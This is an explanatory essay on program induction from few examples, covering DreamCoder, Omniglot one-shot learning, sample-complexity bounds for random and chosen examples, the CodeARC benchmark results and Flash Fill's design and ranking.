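# Learning programs from a few examples: the case for it as a route to data-efficient, interpretable AI, and its limits

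## Learning a program from examples, and what is claimed for it

Program induction is a branch of artificial intelligence in which a computer works out a program from examples of what the program should do. A person supplies a few inputs with the right outputs, and the system looks for a program that reproduces those outputs and, ideally, also gives the right outputs for new inputs. Researchers also call this programming by example, or inductive program synthesis. Its best-known product is Flash Fill, a feature of Microsoft Excel since 2013, which completes a spreadsheet column after the user has typed an entry or two. Most machine learning works differently. A neural network adjusts a very large number of numerical weights over thousands or millions of examples, and a person who inspects the weights afterwards learns little from them. Program induction is attractive because it might need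 far less data and produce a program that a person can read.

### One small task

Ellis, Wong and colleagues, in *DreamCoder* (2020), illustrate the idea with three pairs of lists.

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| 3 8 | 9 4 |
| 7 2 3 | 4 3 8 |
| 4 3 2 | 3 4 5 |

The intended program adds one to every number and reverses the list. But a program that adds one to every number and then swaps the first and last numbers also fits all three pairs, because reversing a list of two or three numbers gives the same result as swapping its ends. The two programs can differ only on lists of four or more. Given 5 1 6 2, the reversing program returns 3 7 2 6 and the swapping program returns 3 2 7 6.

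A learner has to find a program that matches the examples and determine whether it is the program the user had in mind. Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Introduction to Program Synthesis*, describes these as the core difficulties of the field. In his example, the only information given is that the input 6 should produce 720, and the factorial function is one of an enormous number of programs that fit.

The list problem is a *task*, meaning one thing to learn, with its own small set of examples. To solve it, a system needs a language in which to write candidate programs. That is usually a *domain-specific language*, or DSL, a small programming language whose building blocks suit one kind of problem (here, perhaps, "reverse", "add" and "apply this to every member"). The system also needs a *prior*, the weight it gives each program before it sees any example. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the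 evidence:

$$P(\text{program} \mid \text{examples}) \propto P(\text{examples} \mid \text{program}) \times P(\text{program})$$

When the examples are exact, the first factor on the right is 1 for a program that reproduces all of them and 0 for any other. Reversing and swapping both score 1, so the choice between them depends only on the prior. The usual prior gives shorter programs more weight. In the simplest version, a program that takes *n* bits to write down (its *description length*) gets the weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

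A program's length depends on the language, though. A DSL with a built-in "reverse" but no "swap the ends" makes the intended program the shorter of the two, while one with "swap the ends" but no "reverse" would lead the learner to the wrong program from the same examples and by the same rule. Whoever designs the language is therefore guessing which tasks will come up, and a good guess helps a lot. Solar-Lezama describes a small language that can sort, cut and join lists and supports recursion, and gives one example, in which the numbers 1 to 8 become 8 to 1. Infinitely many Python programs fit that example, but in the small language the shortest program that fits is the correct reversal.

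*Search* means proposing candidate programs and testing them on the examples. The computation required rises quickly with program length, because the number of candidates grows roughly as the number of plausible choices at each step raised to the power of the program's length. With ten choices per step, there are a hundred thousand programs of five steps and a million billion of fifteen. One way to keep programs short is to use a *library*, a stock of named functions that the system has learned from earlier tasks. In the illustration by Ellis and colleagues, the library holds a function that adds one to a number and a function that puts a number at the end of a list. The solution reverses the list by applying the second function repeatedly, then applies the add-one function to every member. *Reuse* means using a learned function to solve a task other than the one it came from.

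### Where the idea comes from

The preference for short programs goes back decades. Solomonoff (1964), in *A Formal Theory of Inductive Inference, Part I*, considered how to continue a long sequence of symbols. He proposed weighting sequences by the length of the inputs that cause a universal Turing machine (an idealised computer able to run any program) to print them. The paper was theoretical and, by its own account, had few rigorous results.

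Working systems came in the 1970s. *A Methodology for LISP Program Construction from Examples* (Summers, 1977) described THESYS, which built recursive programs (programs that call themselves) in LISP. THESYS first derived the computation behind each example, then the conditions that separate one case from the next, and finally a recurrence that it could turn into a program. Solar-Lezama calls the method important but rather brittle. *An Algorithm That Infers Theories from Facts* (Shapiro, 1981) worked with logic programs, which are collections of if-then rules. Shapiro's Model Inference System proposed a set of rules and, when a fact contradicted it, traced the mistake to a faulty rule and replaced that rule, much as a programmer debugs. This line of work has been called inductive logic programming since 1990. Its standard problem is to find rules that, given background knowledge and a set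 of positive and negative examples, imply all of the positive examples and none of the negative ones.

Much of the AI community then turned to learning from large, noisy datasets. Interest in learning programs from examples revived in the 1990s but faded when the methods proved not quite good enough to be practical. According to Solar-Lezama, Flash Fill launched the modern wave of interest.

### Handwritten characters from one example

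The best-known early demonstration is *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015), which presents a model that learns an unfamiliar written character from a single image. The model represents the character as a small program for drawing it, which specifies the number of pen strokes, the short movements that make up each stroke, and where each stroke begins relative to the earlier ones. Running the program produces a new drawing with some random variation. To recognise a character, the model finds several programs that could have drawn the one image it has, refits them to each candidate image, and scores how well they account for that image. There are far too many possible drawings to search exhaustively, so the model uses quick heuristics to propose candidate strokes and numerical optimisation to improve the most promising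 ones.

The test used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 characters from 50 alphabets. Participants saw one image of a new character and had to pick another example of it from among 20 different characters from the same alphabet, so guessing would be wrong 95% of the time. People were wrong 4.5% of the time and the stroke program 3.3%. An ordinary convolutional network (the standard type of neural network for images) was wrong 13.5% of the time, and a network designed for one-shot comparison 8.0%.

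The model already knew a good deal about characters before it saw the "one example". Lake and colleagues built in the idea that characters consist of strokes, and the model had learned what strokes are like from 964 characters in 30 other alphabets, including recordings of how people's pens had moved. The neural networks trained on images of the same characters, without the pen recordings. But when the researchers cut the training to five alphabets, the stroke model's performance hardly dropped, while the convolutional network's error rate rose to between 22% and 24%.

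The same program could also do things a classifier cannot, such as draw new examples of a character. Judges who tried to tell these drawings from human ones were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They were right 59% of the time when they watched films of the strokes being made. When the model invented new characters in the style of an alphabet, partly by reusing strokes from the examples, the figure was 49%. These tests compare behaviour and did not require anyone to read a program.

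Neural networks took some years to catch up on the original test, partly because few researchers ran it. Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2019) found in *The Omniglot challenge* that most later researchers had used an easier version, in which the characters to be told apart came from different alphabets, and had added rotated copies to the background set. When they retrained prototypical networks, a leading method, on the original problem, the error rate was 13.7%, against 4.0% on the easier version. The network in *A Relational Model for One-Shot Classification* (Polis and Ilin, 2021), which compares two images part by part, later beat both people and the stroke program.

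| Learner | Errors after 30 background alphabets | Errors after 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke program | 3.3% | 4.0–4.3% |
| Convolutional network | 13.5% | 22.3–24.0% |
| Prototypical network | 13.7% | 29.3–30.8% |
| Part-by-part network of Polis and Ilin | 2.5% | 21% |
| The same, with rotated copies added | 1.75% | 4.9% |

The part-by-part network made no errors when trained on 30 alphabets and allowed to assume that the 20 test images all showed different characters, so that it could match them jointly. People in the 2015 test had no such help. With five alphabets, the network needed the rotated copies to come near the stroke program. It also only classifies, whereas Lake and colleagues had asked for a single model that recognises, draws, parses and invents. *Abstracted Gaussian Prototypes for True One-Shot Concept Learning* (2024) addresses part of that larger challenge. It describes a method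 with no background training or stroke programs that generates characters well and classifies them in a way the paper calls "good (albeit not excellent)". So a learner can recognise a character from one example without anything like a program. The stroke program was more distinctive in needing little preparation and using the same representation for several other tasks.

### The claim and its parts

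Ellis and colleagues made a much broader claim in 2020. Their paper introduced DreamCoder, a system that builds its own library, and applied it to eight domains, from lists to physical laws. They reported that every task came with very little data, such as "five to ten examples" of what the system had to learn, or a single picture. They hoped the results would show that program induction could become a "practical, general-purpose, and data-efficient approach" to building knowledge that people can interpret and machines can reuse. Others had made similar arguments. The review article *Inductive Programming Meets the Real World* had listed small data and comprehensible rules among the field's distinguishing features in 2015, and Cropper, Dumančić and Muggleton (2020), in *Turning 30*, offered inductive logic programming as a remedy for poor generalisation, opacity and the need for large amounts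 of training data. The claim by Ellis and colleagues contains five separate statements, and the evidence may support some much better than others.

They say that a few examples are often enough to specify any one function. This counts only the examples given for each task, not what came before it. Ellis and colleagues typically trained DreamCoder on 100 to 200 tasks, and they write that becoming an expert in a domain "is not a few-shot learning problem". The 2015 review attributes the small numbers to background knowledge that user and system share. Good evidence for the claim would be a system that solves held-out tasks (tasks kept back from training) from five or ten examples each, after modest preparation and in a language that nobody had tailored to the test. The claim would be weaker if systems regularly needed dozens of examples to rule out rivals like the swapping program, or if a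 neural network did equally well from the same examples and preparation.

Ellis and colleagues also offer the intuition that programs "tend to extrapolate rather than merely interpolate". The reversing program, for example, works on a list of four hundred numbers as well as on a list of three, but the swapping program fails on a list of four. To test the claim, researchers could run the programs that fitted every example on inputs well outside the examples' range, such as longer lists, larger numbers or unfamiliar formats, and count how many still give the right output. They would also need to compare the results with *transduction*, where a system predicts the output for a new input without writing a program first. If transduction did equally well on the distant inputs, the advantage would not be specific to programs.

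They claim that learned programs are readable "by design", since programs include the modelling languages that scientists and engineers already use. An author's opinion that some piece of code reads naturally is weak evidence for this, and a small experiment would be much stronger. It would test whether people given the learned program can predict what it will do with a new input, or find and repair a fault, better than people who have seen only the examples. If readers misjudged programs that were short and correct, that would count against this part of the claim, even if everything else went well.

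The relevant measures of reuse are how many solutions to held-out tasks call a function that the system learned from another task, and how much worse the system does when the library is removed. A library whose functions help only with the tasks they came from is just storing old answers, even if it looks impressive.

Another claim for program learning is universality. Any Turing-complete language, meaning one that can express every computation, can in principle represent a solution to any problem that a computer can solve. This is a mathematical result, but whether a learner can find those solutions is an empirical question. Evidence that it can would be one system, with one starting language, that learns in domains its designers had not planned for. It would be evidence against the broad claim if every new domain required a new hand-made language, or if no program of manageable length could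 describe some important kinds of data well. Ellis and colleagues confined themselves to problems whose solutions take "crisp symbolic forms" and remarked that much real-world data is far messier.

### Two obstacles

Ellis and colleagues also give two reasons why program induction had had "relatively limited impact in AI" by 2020. First, earlier systems almost always needed a carefully engineered DSL, because the desired program would be so long in a general-purpose language that its prior probability would be tiny and search would not find it in reasonable time. Second, even with a well-tuned DSL, general-purpose search algorithms had nearly always failed, so most practical systems also used a search procedure designed by hand for that DSL. Engineers had to redo both the DSL and the search procedure for each new domain.

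DreamCoder tried to address these obstacles by learning the library of functions and training a neural network to suggest which ones to try. The obstacles would have shrunk if such a system could work in a new domain without being redesigned and with a practical amount of computing. If engineers instead had to put the same work into choosing training tasks that they once put into designing the language, the gain would be smaller and harder to notice.

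Search is still difficult on tasks much like the one with the three pairs of lists. According to *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026), researchers have tested people on 250 list algorithms, and people can learn such algorithms from examples shown one after another. Building a symbolic system that performed similarly took years of engineering. Its makers limited it to the 100 easier algorithms, and it still searched far more than a person plausibly does. Language models, neural networks trained on large amounts of text and code, can now write the candidate programs. *Analysis of Error Sources in LLM-based Hypothesis Search for Few-Shot Rule Induction* (2025) reports that systems using this approach learn list tasks comparably to people, but are still limited by the quality of the proposed rules and the work needed to refine the programs.

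## Why five to ten examples can be enough, and when they are not

Whether a few examples can single out a program depends on how many rival programs they eliminate and how the learner ranks the rest. After each noise-free example, the learner drops the programs that contradict it and rescales the remaining weights so they sum to 1. Rescaling preserves the ratios between weights, so a program that starts with three times the weight of another keeps that ratio as long as both fit every example. If the data is noisy, the learner needs to reduce the weight of a poorly fitting program instead of dropping it.

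The list task that Ellis and colleagues used to introduce the subject is a small example of this. Suppose a learner considers only four programs, each of which adds one to every number and then rearranges the list. The second column gives the learner's starting weights.

| Rearrangement | At the start | After 3 8 → 9 4 | After 7 2 3 → 4 3 8 | After 4 3 2 → 3 4 5 | Output for 5 1 6 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
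| Sort, largest first | 40% | 40% | 0 | 0 | 7 6 3 2 |
| Reverse | 30% | 30% | 75% | 75% | 3 7 2 6 |
| Move the first number to the end | 20% | 20% | 0 | 0 | 2 7 3 6 |
| Swap the two ends | 10% | 10% | 25% | 25% | 3 2 7 6 |

The first and third examples rule out no programs, because every remaining program predicts them correctly. The list 5 1 6 2 alone would have distinguished all four programs. So the number of examples means little unless we know how they were picked, and the theoretical guarantees are quite different for examples that arrive at random and examples that the learner chooses.

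### Examples that arrive at random

Let the inputs come at random from some fixed distribution, and let a program's error be the probability that it gives the wrong output on a new input from the same source. A program with error *e* fits *N* random examples by luck with probability (1 − *e*)ᴺ, which is at most exp(−*eN*). That is small for any one bad program, but there are a great many bad programs, and some of them may well get through. The remedy is to be stricter with the less plausible ones. If δ is the total risk of failure that the learner will accept, a program with prior *p* gets the share δ*p* of it. The priors sum to at most 1, so the shares sum to at most δ. Setting exp(−*eN*) equal to δ*p* and solving for *e* gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every program that fits all *N* examples satisfies

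$$\text{error} \leq \frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}$$

The proof in this form comes from Chan and Cotterell's *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (2026). They credit the idea to *Occam's Razor* (Blumer, Ehrenfeucht and colleagues, 1987), which showed that any efficient method of finding a nearly minimal hypothesis that fits the observations is also an efficient way to learn.

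For a program with a prior of 2⁻²⁰ (one that takes 20 bits to write down) and δ = 0.05, the numerator is 13.86 + 3.00 = 16.86. With ten examples the bound is 1.69, which guarantees nothing because no error rate can exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 10% takes 169 examples, and lowering it to 1% takes 1,686. A better prior helps only up to a point, because even if the learner was almost certain of the program beforehand, the second term alone leaves a bound of 30% after ten examples.

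This is a worst-case guarantee rather than a forecast, because it has to cover wrong programs that fail on only one input in ten. In many tasks the wrong programs fail on nearly every input, so a few random examples rule them out.

### Examples that the learner chooses

Chan and Cotterell's main result concerns a learner that can choose an input and get the correct output from a user or from an existing program whose code it cannot see. The learner starts with a fixed sample of inputs without outputs, and groups programs that agree on the whole sample. At each turn, it chooses an input from the sample, gets the correct output and discards every program that gives a different one. It stops when one group has more than half of the total weight.

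How useful a question is depends on how the remaining programs divide among the possible answers. If the most popular answer has a quarter of the weight, then any answer eliminates at least three quarters of the weight and makes the surviving programs at least four times as probable, a guaranteed gain of two bits. In general, the guaranteed gain, γ, is minus the base-2 logarithm of the most popular answer's weight. In the table above, 5 1 6 2 would guarantee 1.3 bits as an opening question, since its most popular answer has 40% of the weight.

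The right program therefore starts at weight *p* and grows by a factor of at least 2ᵞ with each answer until it passes one half. If every question guarantees at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

$$\left\lfloor \frac{1}{\gamma}\log_2\frac{1}{2p} \right\rfloor + 1$$

For the same 20-bit program, the logarithm is 19. The learner needs at most 5 examples at four bits per answer and at most 10 at two bits, but may need 20 at one bit. The permitted error does not appear in the formula. The learner still uses a large sample of inputs, 169 for an error of 10%, because the earlier bound applies to the whole sample. But someone has to supply outputs for only the five or ten inputs it queries.

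So five to ten examples can be enough if the answers are exact and each is guaranteed to provide four bits. That guarantee requires that no single answer ever has more than a sixteenth of the weight behind it. This is plausible when outputs are lists or pieces of text, but impossible when they are yes or no, because one of the two answers always has at least half the weight, which limits the guarantee to one bit.

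The most important condition is that no wrong program consistent with all the answers has a higher prior than the right one. If the learner does the calculation exactly, it can finish on the wrong program only when this condition is not met. More answers of the same kind do not help, because the remaining programs keep their ranking. The learner has to ask a question whose answer rules out the higher-ranked wrong program, and it may never do so if it stops as soon as one program passes 50%. Ordinary users also rarely choose examples to rule out rival programs, and the examples that people type into spreadsheets are often ambiguous.

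### A test on Python functions

*CodeARC* (Wei, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) can be used to measure how often ten examples are enough to determine a function in a general-purpose language. The benchmark contains 1,114 Python functions of 2 to 74 lines, from beginners' exercises to competition problems. A language model sees ten inputs with their outputs and has to write a function that behaves identically to the hidden one. It may request further outputs, up to 30 examples in all, and may make two submissions to software that searches for an input on which its program and the hidden function disagree.

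The best model Wei and colleagues tested was o3-mini. Its first program for each problem fitted all ten starting examples in 67.6% of cases but passed the search for disagreements in only 38.9%. More than two in five of the programs that fitted all ten examples were therefore wrong. With the extra examples and the feedback, o3-mini eventually solved 52.7% of the problems. Newer models would presumably do better than o3-mini, which dates from early 2025, but the ten examples would be just as ambiguous for them, so they would have to guess better among the programs that fit.

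Chan and Cotterell used the same benchmark to test their method, with a language model's own probabilities as the prior. The model writes 64 candidate programs. The method runs each of them on a sample of 64 inputs, groups the programs that behave alike, and queries the input whose output should reduce uncertainty most. If too few candidates survive, the model writes new ones using the latest answers. They compared this method with the original CodeARC procedure, in which the model chooses its own queries, on six open models, starting from either one or ten examples.

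The largest gain in accuracy was 22 percentage points, from 11% to 33%, for Olmo3-7B with ten starting examples. The largest saving was 10.5 examples, for Qwen2.5-7B with one starting example, where the average fell from 19.5 to 9.0. One model, Ministral-8B, did worse with the new method in both settings. These are the results with one starting example:

| Model | Original procedure: correct | New method: correct | New method: stopped on a wrong program | New method: no candidate fitted |
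|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.2-3B | 13% | 17% | 34% | 49% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 13% | 21% | 40% | 38% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 23% | 52% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 25% | 33% | 36% | 30% |
| Olmo3-7B | 6% | 24% | 63% | 13% |
| Ministral-8B | 24% | 17% | 42% | 40% |

If the prior were well calibrated, a learner that stops once a program has more than half the weight would be right more than half the time. With these models, it was right in 28% to 48% of the runs in which it stopped that way. Some of the shortfall arises because the final check searches for unusual inputs outside the sample, and some because 64 candidates only crudely approximate the set of all possible programs. But Chan and Cotterell also measured the prior directly, and for every model the program with the most weight was right far less often than its weight would predict. They caution that the benchmark's functions may not be the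 ones a person would find most plausible.

The runs that returned a program used only 2.3 to 2.7 examples on average, including the one they started with. By comparison, the 20-bit program from the worked example would need 20 to 28 questions at the average rate guaranteed in these runs, 0.70 to 0.99 bits per question. The runs were short because the models began with most of their weight on a few candidates. This saved examples when the top candidate was right, but the learner stopped just as quickly when it was wrong.

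Choosing the questions carefully made only a modest difference. Picking them at random roughly halved the guaranteed information, but added only about one example per run and changed accuracy by at most six points. Returning the top-ranked candidate after a single example, with no questions, was already correct in 14% to 22% of cases. The outcome of a run depended mostly on whether the model had written a correct candidate in the first place. All six models are small and well behind the best of 2026, so the results do not show how well calibrated a much stronger model's prior would be.

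### The cost of search

Both bounds assume that the learner can consider every program with nonzero weight. With ten choices per step, a computer that tests a million programs a second can get through all 100,000 five-step programs in a tenth of a second, but it would need about three million years for all 10²⁰ twenty-step programs.

The number of examples needed grows far more slowly than the number of candidate programs. If all programs of a given length have equal weight, the bound for random examples is 146 examples to learn a five-step program to within 10% error, and 491 for a twenty-step program. That is a little over three times as many examples for a million billion times as many candidates. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) compares this with gradient training, the usual way of fitting a neural network by many small adjustments to its weights.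 Gradient training avoids the enormous search, but it can need exponentially many examples for some families of short programs.

A learned library makes the search easier by shortening the programs, while a language model does so by guessing programs that are more likely to be correct. If the model writes a correct program once in a thousand attempts, 3,000 attempts have a 95% chance of finding one, no matter how long the program is. If it writes one only once in 10²⁰ attempts, the search is still impractical.

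### Programs and networks with the same examples

Singhal and colleagues compared the two approaches on 13 yes-or-no tasks with 200 labelled examples each. In one task, the input is a string of 100 bits, and the label depends on whether ten particular positions, unknown to the learner, contain an odd or an even number of ones. There are about 17 trillion possible sets of ten positions, but each random example rules out roughly half of the wrong ones, so 44 examples leave about one wrong set and 200 leave practically none. The examples contain more than enough information to identify the positions, and the difficulty is extracting it.

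The method shows a language model 100 of the 200 examples, collects up to five Python programs, and keeps the one that does best on the other 100. With GPT-5 Thinking, which could run code as it worked, the resulting programs were 100% accurate on ten of the 13 tasks. Networks trained from scratch on the same 200 examples stayed close to 50% on the ten-position task, no better than guessing. A small network trained on 100,000 examples fit its training data perfectly but was still no better than chance on new strings. When all the examples were 10 symbols long, the programs for spotting a fixed pattern and for a three-position version of the task remained 100% accurate on strings of 100 symbols, while the networks fell to chance.

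This is good evidence that programs extrapolate, but it is a lopsided comparison of data efficiency, because GPT-5 had also been trained on a large part of the world's text and code. In one recorded run on recognising 100-digit primes, the model first tried rules about digits, then remainders, and finally the Miller–Rabin test, a standard algorithm for primality. Nobody could derive that algorithm from a hundred labelled numbers, so the model evidently recognised the problem and used an algorithm it had learned in training. Open models with around 30 billion parameters, used in the same role but unable to run code, stayed near chance on most tasks.

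A fairer comparison uses the same model for both methods. GPT-5 Thinking had the same 200 examples and could run code in both cases. It scored 79% on the ten-position task and 62% on primes when it predicted the labels directly, and 100% on both when it had to produce a program. Pretraining was the same, so the higher scores came from writing and checking a program.

No method did better than chance when the labels came from SHA-256, a cryptographic hash function, even though a short program can compute them. The examples contain no clues to that program, so the model had no basis for proposing it. On five ordinary tables of data, such as one for predicting income, program search did only about as well as the standard statistical methods.

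*Stochastic Summaries* (Stanek and Murali, 2026) uses no language model. It compares learned programs with a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, given the same examples. The programs make random choices and generate tree-shaped data, such as search trees or arithmetic expressions, and the task is to find a program whose output is distributed like the examples. The transformer was first trained on 10,000 random trees, which taught it the format but nothing about the data in question. The table gives the share of runs in which the program fitted new data better than the transformer did.

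| What the data are like | 10 examples | 30 | 100 | 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recursive structure | 43% | 56% | 82% | 91% |
| Values in order, as in a sorted list | 59% | 73% | 89% | 93% |
| Each value close to its neighbour's | 56% | 38% | 14% | 3% |
| A value that counts or sums the values below it | 63% | 65% | 57% | 39% |

In the first two rows, the programs' lead grows with more examples, but in the last two they lose. Their language builds a tree from the top down, so it cannot easily express a total at the top that depends on parts not yet generated. In the third row, the language can express the right program, but the search rarely finds it. More examples do not fix either problem.

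With ten examples, the results were roughly even. The scoring slightly favored the programs because it left out new trees that were impossible under a program, which made up 7% to 12% of the total at ten examples. The programs had a clear advantage between 30 and 300 examples, but only where the language suited the data.

The same split appeared in a collection of real regular expressions (the search patterns that programmers use). The learned programs generated valid expressions 51% to 54% of the time, compared with at most 24% for transformers given equally few examples. But when an expression had to refer back to an earlier part of itself, the programs got the reference wrong 77% of the time, compared with 25% to 39% for the transformers.

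### Where the prior comes from

A prior of 2⁻²⁰ already reflects a lot of work adapting the language to the problem. Suppose the same function would take 200 bits to write in a language that nobody had adapted. At four bits per answer, the bound for chosen examples would rise from 5 to 50. For random examples and a 10% error, it would rise from 169 to 1,417. The 180 bits saved by the adapted language must have come from something other than the examples, so a system that needs few examples per task may still need a lot of data overall.

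Sometimes the knowledge that makes a few examples enough comes from a designer. Stanek and Murali used no large training set, but they wrote a language for tree-shaped data, and their results closely follow what that language can and cannot express. This kind of human knowledge is hard to quantify.

DreamCoder builds up a prior from 100 to 200 training tasks with five to ten examples each, so it sees between 500 and 2,000 examples before the first held-out task. Neural networks can also build up a prior from earlier tasks. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) describes meta-learning, in which a network trains on a long series of small learning problems until it generalises well from a few examples. In a 2025 paper, McCoy and Griffiths used meta-learning to produce a network that can learn an artificial language (a set of strings that obey some rule) from as few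 as ten strings.

Tarshish and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"*, re-examined a network that had gone through 25,000 practice episodes, each on a language drawn from a prior over short programs, before it saw ten strings from the language it was to learn. They argue that even this practice did not give the network a real prior. When they trained it for longer on the ten strings, its predictions for new strings got worse. After 1,000 examples of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, it could correctly predict the end of a string only up to 38 of each letter. A Bayesian program learner given as many examples found the rule itself, which works for any number. Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz (2025), in *Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors*,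 also doubt that the practice instils a preference for simple rules, and suggest that the network acquires useful internal mechanisms instead.

Pretraining is the largest source of information beyond the examples, and the hardest to audit. The functions in CodeARC come from three public collections of programming problems, and a model may have seen some of them, with solutions, during pretraining. Wei and colleagues hid the functions' names for a similar reason. With the names visible, o3-mini solved 59.5% of the problems instead of 52.7%, so the names helped even when the model had all the examples. Information can also get in less obviously. In Chan and Cotterell's one-example runs, the method had access to all ten of the benchmark's examples when it drew its sample of test inputs. When they rebuilt the sample from the one visible example, their best model's accuracy dropped from 34% to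 28%, though the accuracy of the other five barely changed.

The small numbers still matter to someone with a new task to teach, who has to provide that many examples after the 25,000 practice episodes are over. Whether the practice is worthwhile depends on how many later tasks can use the same prior. It would be very wasteful for a single task, but spread over a million tasks it comes to a fortieth of an episode each.

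## Text editing in spreadsheets

Flash Fill grew out of a study of Excel help forums. Gulwani (2011), in *Automating String Processing in Spreadsheets Using Input-Output Examples*, found that people often struggled to rearrange text and usually explained what they wanted by giving examples. An expert would write a program, the user would post a row where it failed, and the exchange could take days. Gulwani built Flash Fill to take over the expert's part.

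A Flash Fill program makes its output by joining pieces. A piece is either fixed text or a stretch copied from the input. The program can find each end of a stretch by counting characters from the left or right of the input, or by matching the text on either side, as in "the second place where a space comes before a capital letter". A program can also repeat a group of pieces in a loop, or choose between cases, for example to add an area code only to phone numbers that lack one.

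Gulwani deliberately left many features out of the language. Its patterns cannot contain alternatives such as "a digit or a hyphen", and it has no arithmetic or knowledge of dates. These limits let the system list every pattern that matches at a given spot, which would be impractical in a richer language.

### From "Alan Turing" to "A.T."

When a user types "A.T." next to "Alan Turing", Flash Fill finds every program in its language that fits the example, apart from some with complicated loops, and stores them in a graph. The output has four characters, so the graph has five points, one before each character and one at the end. An arrow runs from each point to every later one, ten in total. Each arrow stands for a stretch of the output and carries all the expressions that could produce it. The arrow for "A" carries the fixed text "A" and every way of copying that letter from the name. The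 name contains no full stops, so an arrow whose stretch includes one carries only fixed text, unless a loop can produce the stretch. Any route from the first point to the last, with one expression chosen from each arrow along the way, gives a program that fits.

This saves a lot of space. Suppose there are ten ways to describe where the "A" starts and ten to describe where it ends, and the same for the "T". That gives 100 ways to copy each letter and, leaving loops aside, 10,608 programs. The graph stores them as four lists of ten positions each, plus ten pieces of fixed text, for a total of 50 items. This method of storing and combining sets of consistent programs without listing them is called *version space algebra*. Real sets are much larger. Singh and Gulwani (2015) report in *Predicting a Correct Program in Programming by Example* that Flash Fill finds more than ten million programs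 that turn "Roger" into "Mr. Roger".

Here are eight of the programs that turn "Alan Turing" into "A.T.", with their outputs for three other names. Each program puts a full stop after every letter it outputs.

| Letters used | Grace Hopper | Alan Mathison Turing | Jean-Pierre Serre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "A" and "T" | A.T. | A.T. | A.T. |
| First character, then always "T" | G.T. | A.T. | J.T. |
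| First and sixth characters | G. . | A.M. | J.P. |
| First character and sixth from the end | G.H. | A.T. | J. . |
| First two capitals | G.H. | A.M. | J.P. |
| First capital and first capital after a space | G.H. | A.M. | J.S. |
| First and last capitals | G.H. | A.T. | J.S. |
| Every capital, using a loop | G.H. | A.M.T. | J.P.S. |

If the user adds "G.H." for Grace Hopper, Flash Fill builds a second graph and intersects it with the first, keeping only the expressions that work for both names. This removes the fixed letters "A" and "T", and also "sixth character", because the "H" is the seventh. But "sixth from the end" remains, since Turing and Hopper both have six letters. This leaves five of the eight programs.

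Given "Alan Mathison Turing", the programs fall into three groups, which return "A.M.", "A.T." and "A.M.T.". The user could want any of these. Choosing "A.M.T." would leave only the loop, while choosing either of the others would leave two programs, which return different answers for "Jean-Pierre Serre".

Sometimes no single set of pieces fits every example, as when some dates contain slashes and others hyphens. Flash Fill then sorts the examples into as few groups as it can, finds a program for each group, and looks for a test on the input that distinguishes the groups. Gulwani's prototype also highlighted any cell for which the remaining programs gave different answers. The user had to resolve only the differences that affected rows in the spreadsheet, so many programs could remain as long as they gave the same answers for those rows.

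### Choosing among the programs that fit

With one example, the result depends on which program ranks first. Gulwani wrote the original ranking by hand. It ranked programs higher if they had fewer pieces, copied text rather than inserting fixed text, and used patterns rather than character counts. These rules are sensible but can conflict. Read literally, the rule about fewer pieces favours a program that prints "A.T." for everyone, because that program has only one piece, even though that piece is fixed text.

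Singh and Gulwani give two requests from Excel users that show why a simple rule is not enough to decide whether a program should insert a letter as fixed text or copy it from the input. One user wanted "Roger" to become "Mr. Roger", so the "r" in "Mr." had to be fixed text, even though a program could copy an "r" from "Roger". Another wanted "Mark Sipser" to become "M.Sipser", so the "M" had to be copied from the input. Both are single letters, so a rule based on length gets one of them wrong.

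They solved this by learning the ranking. Each expression gets a score from features such as its length relative to the output, whether its neighbours are fixed text, and how common its pattern is. Training adjusts the weights of these features so that at least one correct program outranks all the incorrect ones. They had 175 tasks from the Excel team and help forums, with five examples each. In one random split, they trained on 52 tasks and tested on the other 123.

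| Examples needed | Hand-written ranking | Learned ranking |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0 tasks | 91 tasks |
| One or two | 18 tasks | 110 tasks |
| All five, or more | 72 tasks | 4 tasks |

The average number of examples needed fell from 4.17 to 1.48, and the new ranking added about 20 milliseconds per task. Given one example, Flash Fill had solved none of the tasks, and with the new ranking it solved 74% of them. The language and the examples stayed the same, so the ranking alone accounts for the improvement. Training on only 35 tasks gave almost the same average, 1.52. So few were presumably enough because the language had already excluded most of the programs nobody would want.

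### Speed, success and failures in use

Gulwani's 2011 prototype averaged less than 0.1 seconds per problem on a test set of more than 100. One round of examples was usually enough if the user began with an example of each format in the column, and columns typically had one to three formats. The hardest case took four rounds, and no case needed more than ten examples. Gulwani found no task that the language could express but the system could not learn.

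However, there were many tasks the language could not express, such as turning a date into a day of the week. In such cases the system may still find a program that fits the examples. If the example turns "nov" into "November", a tool that has no built-in information about months can learn to add "ember", and will then turn "jan" into "Janember". *FlashFill++* (Cambronero, Gulwani and colleagues, 2022) uses this example to explain why users wanted support for dates.

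A wrong rule can also give the right answers. One of Gulwani's colleagues had a list of web addresses with their page hits, and wanted to keep the hits only for addresses in a folder called "pictures". The prototype filled in the column correctly, but the program it had learned counted slashes. Every address in the "pictures" folder had six, and the others had fewer. The program would also have kept the hits for a page stored equally deep in another folder.

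FlashFill++ has more than 40 operators, including some for dates and for rounding numbers, while the original FlashFill had three that worked directly on text. Adding operators makes the search slower and creates more ways to fit an example by accident, so Cambronero and colleagues gave language designers two new controls. The first, a *cut*, uses the input to suggest which values to consider when the search cannot work backwards from the output, as with rounding, where infinitely many numbers round to 3.5. The second is an order of precedence, which makes the search try some operators only after the preferred ones have failed. For example, FlashFill++ rounds a number only if no number in the input already gives the right output.

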